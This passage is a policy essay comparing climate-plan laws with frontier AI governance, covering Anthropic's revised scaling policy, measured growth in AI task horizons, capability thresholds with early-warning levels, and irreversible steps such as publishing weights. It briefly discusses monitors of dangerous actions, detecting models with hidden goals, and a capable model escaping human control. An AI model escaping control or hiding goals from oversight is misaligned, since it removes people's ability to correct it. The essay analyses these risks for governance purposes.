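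The remaining option is to promise not to go further until the method exists. Anthropic used to promise something close to this, regardless of what other companies did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels".

Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful developer paused while the others carried on, it says, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation hadn't yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

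The new policy still includes two conditional promises to delay. Both concern models that could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or that double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
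- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead and needs another 12 months of alignment work. Under the first promise it would wait while its lead lasted, and could then go ahead with at least three months of the work undone. If a careless competitor were level with it, neither promise would apply. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it would not have to. It clarified in April that it remains free to pause, and it used that freedom in November when it postponed training its next model.

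GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, gives the change a qualified defence in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He reads the policy as containing almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because the company promises to make a good argument but also decides what counts as one. The policy gives the final decision to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, who need the board's approval if the argument relies heavily on what competitors are doing. It requires outside review of a risk report if the company's oversight trust asks for one, or if the report covers the most capable class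 of models and the public version leaves out important information.

Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge is an argument for a law. A single company's promise is weak because its competitors needn't follow it, whereas a statute can bind every developer in its jurisdiction. Anthropic makes much the same point when it writes that outside bodies should probably govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. A law in California or the EU wouldn't bind a developer that operates only in China, so some of the problem would remain.

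SB 53 doesn't supply such a stopping rule, and may discourage companies from adopting one, because it holds developers to whatever their frameworks promise. Anthropic doesn't give this as a reason, and says it deals with the California statute in separate documents. But any company's lawyer can see that a commitment binds the company more than a goal does. Voluntary promises are therefore a poor basis for the stopping rule, and the legislature should write it.

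A legislator adapting Article 22 could then divide its clause on levers and funding into parts that ask for different things:

- for known measures, such as classifiers and protection of the weights, the plan gives dates and budgets, as a climate plan does;
- for alignment research, it names the unsolved problems, the resources for each, and the tests by which outsiders will judge progress;
- for more capable models, it states which step the developer will not take until an outside reviewer has accepted the evidence that its methods work.

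Suppose a developer promises to find at least nine of the ten models with hidden goals by June 2028, and plans to train a much more capable model that autumn. In June it finds only six. Under a best-efforts standard it may have done nothing wrong, because the research was harder than anybody expected, and the regulator should not fine it. But the developer shouldn't train the new model. The law can excuse the missed milestone and keep the stop on training in force, while the developer goes on selling the models it has already shown to be acceptable.

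## Slow climate change and fast AI progress

A developer that promises to reach a milestone by June 2028 has to guess what its models will be able to do by then. Article 22 required companies to set targets much further ahead, in five-year steps up to 2050. A critic could object that frontier AI changes so much in a year that such a timetable would be worthless, and that even a plan revised every year would usually be out of date.

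Whether the critic is right depends on how fast the hazard grows, how fast a company can respond, and how fast the law can change. In climate policy all three are slow. In AI the hazard may grow quickly while the law changes slowly. AI companies can take some precautions within minutes but need years for others.

### Why five-year targets suit carbon dioxide and kilns

Carbon dioxide emissions, now 43.3 Gt a year, add about 0.02 °C to global warming each year, or 0.1 °C in five years. People have emitted roughly 2,600 Gt since 1850, so another year adds less than 2% to the total. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2013 that between 15% and 40% of the carbon dioxide people emit will remain in the air for more than 1,000 years. A target set in 2025 for 2030 may turn out to be too weak, but it will still concern the same gas and nearly the same climate.

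Companies also respond slowly, because their equipment lasts for decades. A cement kiln can run for about 40 years, with a major refit after about 25. If the hypothetical cement maker refits its kilns in 2028 without leaving room for carbon capture equipment, its next good opportunity to add it may not come until the early 2050s. A 2030 target makes the company consider carbon capture before it orders the refit, and a 2050 target sets what the kilns must eventually achieve. Monthly targets would add little, because rebuilding a kiln takes longer than a month.

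The EU's due diligence directive was no faster. The European Commission proposed it in February 2022, and the largest companies originally had to comply from July 2027. In 2025 the EU postponed this to July 2028, before it deleted Article 22. The original timetable allowed almost five and a half years between proposal and compliance, in which carbon dioxide adds only a little over 0.1 °C of warming. California was quicker with SB 53, which took about nine months from introduction to signature and another three to take effect. But AI can change significantly even while legislators are writing a law. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules specifically for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

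### How fast the length of AI tasks grows

The most widely used measure of the speed of AI progress is how fast the time horizon, the length of tasks that models can complete, grows. In its new Time Horizon 1.1 estimates, METR (January 2026) found that the horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

Some of the apparent acceleration came from a change in the tests. METR had added longer tasks and removed or repaired flawed ones. This lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes progress between them look faster. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The lengths of the longest tasks are also the least certain, because METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks it put at eight hours or more and estimated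 the rest.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of hacking task models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than the faster trend predicted. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results at the same 80% success rate, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

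AISI's measurements also have problems. Only six of its tasks last eight hours or more, and the longest lasts 12 hours. AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task, because without the limit models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated slower growth, with a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking since 2024.

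By August 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update for METR with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the best models now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this task length still doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

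In the update, the models did worse at work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. A short doubling time for software therefore doesn't mean that every dangerous ability grows at the same speed.

### A factor of 8 in one year and 33,000 in five

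If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 8 (2³) between one yearly review and the next, and by a factor of about 33,000 (2¹⁵) over five years. A horizon of 40 hours would become 1.3 million hours in those five years, or about 650 years of full-time work for one person.

If a developer promised that by 2031 its monitors would catch 99% of dangerous actions in 650-year tasks, nobody could test the promise. METR counts something as a long task only if people can't easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems would not make a thousand-hour task, and it is hard to say what a single 650-year task would be.

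The multiplication is not a forecast either. Small differences in the doubling time produce enormous differences after five years:

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, since 2019 (METR) | 196 days | 3.6 times | 640 times |
| Hacking, since 2024 (The Decoder) | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 1,500 times |
| Hacking, since late 2024 (AISI) | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 7,000 times |
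| Round figure | 4 months | 8 times | 33,000 times |
| Software, November update (Faisal) | 3.6 months | 10 times | 100,000 times |
| Software, since 2024, January estimate (METR) | 89 days | 17 times | 1.5 million times |

The highest five-year figure is more than 2,000 times the lowest, although every row extends a measured trend. Growth may also slow. METR points out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so past data can't show where the curve will flatten.

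Data from real work suggest that models can handle only shorter tasks. Naam calculates that models at Google complete 80% of real research tasks that take a person about 9 minutes. For OpenAI, the equivalent task length is about 16 minutes after he adjusts for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

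That weakens the case for alarming extrapolations, but AI still changes quickly relative to a yearly plan. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents succeeded at 13% of research tasks lasting four to eight hours in March and at 35% in the latest figures. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The median researcher there used about $1,500 worth of agents a day in September and $2,400 in October, so a company's use of its own models can also change considerably within a month.

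### When each law requires a new plan

All three plan duties require companies to revise their plans at least once a year. They differ more in what else can force a revision.

| | Regular revision | What can require an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 | Every 12 months | No event named |
| SB 53 | At least once a year, with a summary of risks from internal use normally every three months | The triggers that the developer writes into its own framework; each new frontier model also needs a report |
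| EU code | An assessment of the framework at least every 12 months, and a new report on the most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions | Serious incidents or near misses, or material changes in how the developer builds models, in what a model can do or in how well its safeguards work |

If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 8-fold in 12 months, 2.8-fold in six and 1.7-fold in three. A legislator who wanted no more than one doubling between reviews would need three reviews a year. But abilities don't change on a fixed schedule. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A yearly review held that June would have come before all three were finished.

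Even if companies must review each new model, they can miss a change in its abilities. After AISI published its results for Mythos Preview, it received a later version of the model. In 3 of 10 attempts, this version completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. AISI also found that models do better the more text it lets them process, so a criminal with a large budget may get more out of a model than a tester with a small budget. The EU code handles such cases better than SB 53 because it refers to changes in the model's abilities, whatever caused them.

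Event triggers would be useful in a climate law too. If the cement maker had doubled its emissions in January by buying a competitor, Article 22 would have let it wait until the next yearly update to revise its plan. The delay would have been tolerable because the company would still have had decades to cut the extra emissions.

### How much warning a capability threshold needs

With a capability threshold, a developer's duty depends on what its models can do instead of on a fixed date such as 2028. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can break into a well-defended company network on its own, it will protect the model's weights against government hackers before using or selling it. The duty may not apply for years if progress is slow, but it applies early if progress is fast.

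This only works if the developer gets a warning before the threshold and has time to finish the safeguards. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 100 hours, the security work takes nine months, and the developer tests its models every three months. A model could pass the warning level just after a test, so the developer needs 12 months in all. If the horizon doubles every D months, the warning level is:

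100 hours ÷ 2^(12/D)

With a doubling time of four months, this is the 100-hour threshold divided by 8, or 12.5 hours. Allowing for measurement error lowers it further. The upper end of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate. To allow for an error that large, the developer would have to start work at a measured horizon of about 5.4 hours. If the doubling time were three months, the level would be about 2.7 hours with the same allowance.

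A developer that waits for a model to reach the threshold before ordering the security equipment will be many months late. Safeguards can also take longer than planned. The first phase of Anthropic's prototype for extreme security was delayed by more than four months, which is long enough for a whole doubling. A law on corporate plans should require developers to state how long each safeguard takes to build and the warning level that follows from it. Outsiders could then redo the calculation with a different doubling time.

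### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic has a threshold for how much AI speeds up its research, and people already disagree about whether its models have crossed it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), describes it as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development.

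In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the claim. Its best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on tasks that people can easily measure, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the earlier rate, just short of the threshold. If the whole speed-up counts, Anthropic has reached the threshold.

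Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but is giving her own reading of the report, thinks the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that could help outsiders decide.

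Some safeguards were still missing in mid-October, when Anthropic had not yet met its goal of recording all critical AI development. If Cotra is right, the capability arrived before the safeguards were complete. When a company applies a threshold whose definition is disputed, it has a reason to keep debating while it finishes the safeguards. With an interval of 1.3 to 3, a cautious rule for disputed scores would have treated the threshold as passed.

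### Slow hardware and uncertain forecasts

Some of the infrastructure for AI takes as long to build as heavy industry does. A chip factory takes several years, and a new high-voltage power line can take a decade. A large data centre often takes a year or two, although the developer xAI said in 2024 that it had set one up in 122 days inside an existing factory. Regulators can know about much of this construction in advance. If a developer applies for a 500-megawatt grid connection two years before it needs the power, it can include dates for securing that site in its plan, just as the cement maker does for its kilns.

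But hardware sets only a loose limit on what models can do, because developers keep getting more ability out of the same chips. Slow construction therefore helps legislators set a timetable for protecting sites, but it helps them much less in predicting what models will be able to do.

Spending limits could still slow progress. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a blog post about METR's January figures, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. A developer that raises that share from 1% to 50% can give reinforcement learning 50 times as much compute without buying more chips, but after that the share can at most double. The argument is plausible, but the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update shows no slowdown so far.

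Forecasters have trouble keeping up with AI progress. When Cotra published forecasts of AI's software abilities in early 2026, the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours, and the earlier trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. By November the best measured time horizon was about a working week, though on a different set of tasks.

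Predictions of disaster vary even more. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who now expects an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI improving AI, in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow a government. The magazine calls his view an outlier and reports that most people who worry about such risks think they are more likely a few years away. Many of their assumptions remain hotly contested.

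Legislators don't have to decide how fast AI will progress if they use thresholds. Suppose the time horizon is 40 hours today and a safeguard has to be ready when it reaches 320 hours, which is three doublings away. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the developer has one year. If it doubles every 12 months, the developer has three. A law that set a deadline two years from now would be a year late in the first case and would make the developer spend money a year early in the second. A threshold would require the safeguard at the right time in both cases, as long as somebody keeps testing and the developer starts early enough.

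### Climate tipping points and Ojanen's comparison

Climate change isn't always gradual. A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets could each reach theirs at about 1.5 °C, with possible ranges of 0.8 to 3 °C for Greenland and 1 to 3 °C for West Antarctica. Tropical coral reefs may die off within about a decade of passing theirs. Greenland's ice would probably take thousands of years to melt, but the melting would raise sea level by about 7 metres and might be impossible to stop.

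The cement maker can't know which tonne of carbon dioxide would push an ice sheet past its tipping point. Governments deal with this uncertainty by setting a temperature limit and trying to stay below it. The same reasoning applies to a capability threshold with an early warning level. The main difference is that climate change allows more time to respond. At 0.02 °C of warming a year, governments have decades to notice that they are approaching the limit.

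Ojanen (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Governance Problems*, compares climate change and AI on eight attributes that affect how well governments can deal with them:

- scientific certainty;
- spatiality, or where the effects occur;
- temporality, or when they occur;
- linearity, or whether effects grow in proportion to their causes;
- path dependence, or how far early choices restrict later ones;
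- accountability;
- the capacity to address the problem;
- the costs involved.

He finds that climate change involves a more obvious conflict between generations and might therefore be the harder long-term problem. A voter who pays €500 a year towards cutting emissions may die before most of the benefit arrives. If AI could cause a catastrophe within ten years, the same voter would be protecting herself and her children by paying to reduce that risk. Fast AI progress therefore gives people a selfish reason to support a law on AI, which is an advantage over climate policy.

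But Ojanen's finding concerns long-term governance, and a problem that is easier to govern over the long term can still leave governments less time to act. An article in Resources, a magazine on energy and environmental economics, makes this point and calls AI "climate change on steroids". The greatest climate risks lie decades or centuries ahead, whereas some AI experts expect catastrophic risks within several years, so the article concludes that efforts to reduce the AI risks must begin immediately. Voters may also fail to act in their own interest if they don't believe the danger is close, and the forecasts are easy to doubt.

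Ojanen finds that both problems could have irreversible effects, through climate tipping points or misaligned advanced AI, and recommends precaution for both. This counts against a simple contrast in which only AI's effects are irreversible.

### Repair after a missed target

Climate scientists call it overshoot when warming passes 1.5 °C and later returns to that level. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt of carbon dioxide, lowering the temperature by 0.1 °C would mean removing about 220 Gt from the air, or about five years of present emissions. If people removed 5 Gt a year more than they still emitted, this would take more than 40 years. The newer removal methods currently remove about 1.3 million tonnes a year, and at that rate it would take about 170,000 years.

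Repair is therefore possible in principle, but very slow and incomplete. Lower temperatures would not bring back extinct species, and the sea would keep rising for a long time. Still, each tonne removed helps somewhat, and people could keep correcting the mistake for as long as they were able and willing.

Many AI failures are easier to repair than that. A developer can stop a training run in minutes, withdraw a model from its own servers within a day, and retrain a weak classifier within weeks. OpenAI contained its agents after the July breach of Hugging Face. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, nobody can collect all the copies. If a much more capable model escaped human control altogether, people might be unable to correct anything.

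Economists have a standard argument for treating such steps differently. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that waiting has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible and people will learn more later. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring $100 million in benefits, with a 1% chance of a catastrophe that costs $50 billion. The expected loss is $500 million, which is more than the benefits of publishing now. If six months of tests would reveal whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would reduce the benefits to $80 million, waiting is worth about $79 million, because the developer would publish in the 99% of cases where the model turns out to be safe.

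The example assumes that the tests work, which is doubtful for the most capable models. If they don't, waiting helps less, but the irreversible step is no safer. A plan law can make developers list the steps they could not undo, without needing an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. These would include publishing weights, and probably letting a new model take over much of the research on its successor. The strictest checks belong before these steps. A developer could test a reversible change, such as a new feature for 1,000 users, with lighter checks and a commitment to withdraw it if needed.

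### Timetables for slow safeguards and triggers for fast models

Five-year targets for models' abilities or risks make no sense for frontier AI, but dates are still useful for work whose duration the developer can estimate. Securing a data centre, hiring and clearing security staff, and preparing an older model to take over customers' work all take months or years. A developer whose plan contains only triggers may put off this work until a test result requires it. The plan should therefore set start and finish dates for the work, and bring them forward if the measured doubling time gets shorter.

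Yearly reviews remain useful for matters that change slowly, such as who can order a pause, whether outside testers had enough access, and whether the thresholds still make sense, but they are too infrequent to be the only check on capability. Anthropic's older policy called for a new assessment once a model's effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation, had increased fourfold, or once six months' worth of further improvements had accumulated. A law could similarly require a review after every new frontier model, after every serious incident or unexpected jump in ability, and at least every three months.

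No legislature will amend a statute that often, so a regulator should be able to change the numbers. The European Commission can adjust the AI Act's compute threshold itself, while the California department that reviews the state's definitions can only recommend changes to the legislature. Regulators can also be slow, so the law needs a rule for when a review is late or its result is disputed. The rule could let the developer keep running models it has already shown to be acceptable, but bar it from starting the next frontier training run until the review is complete.
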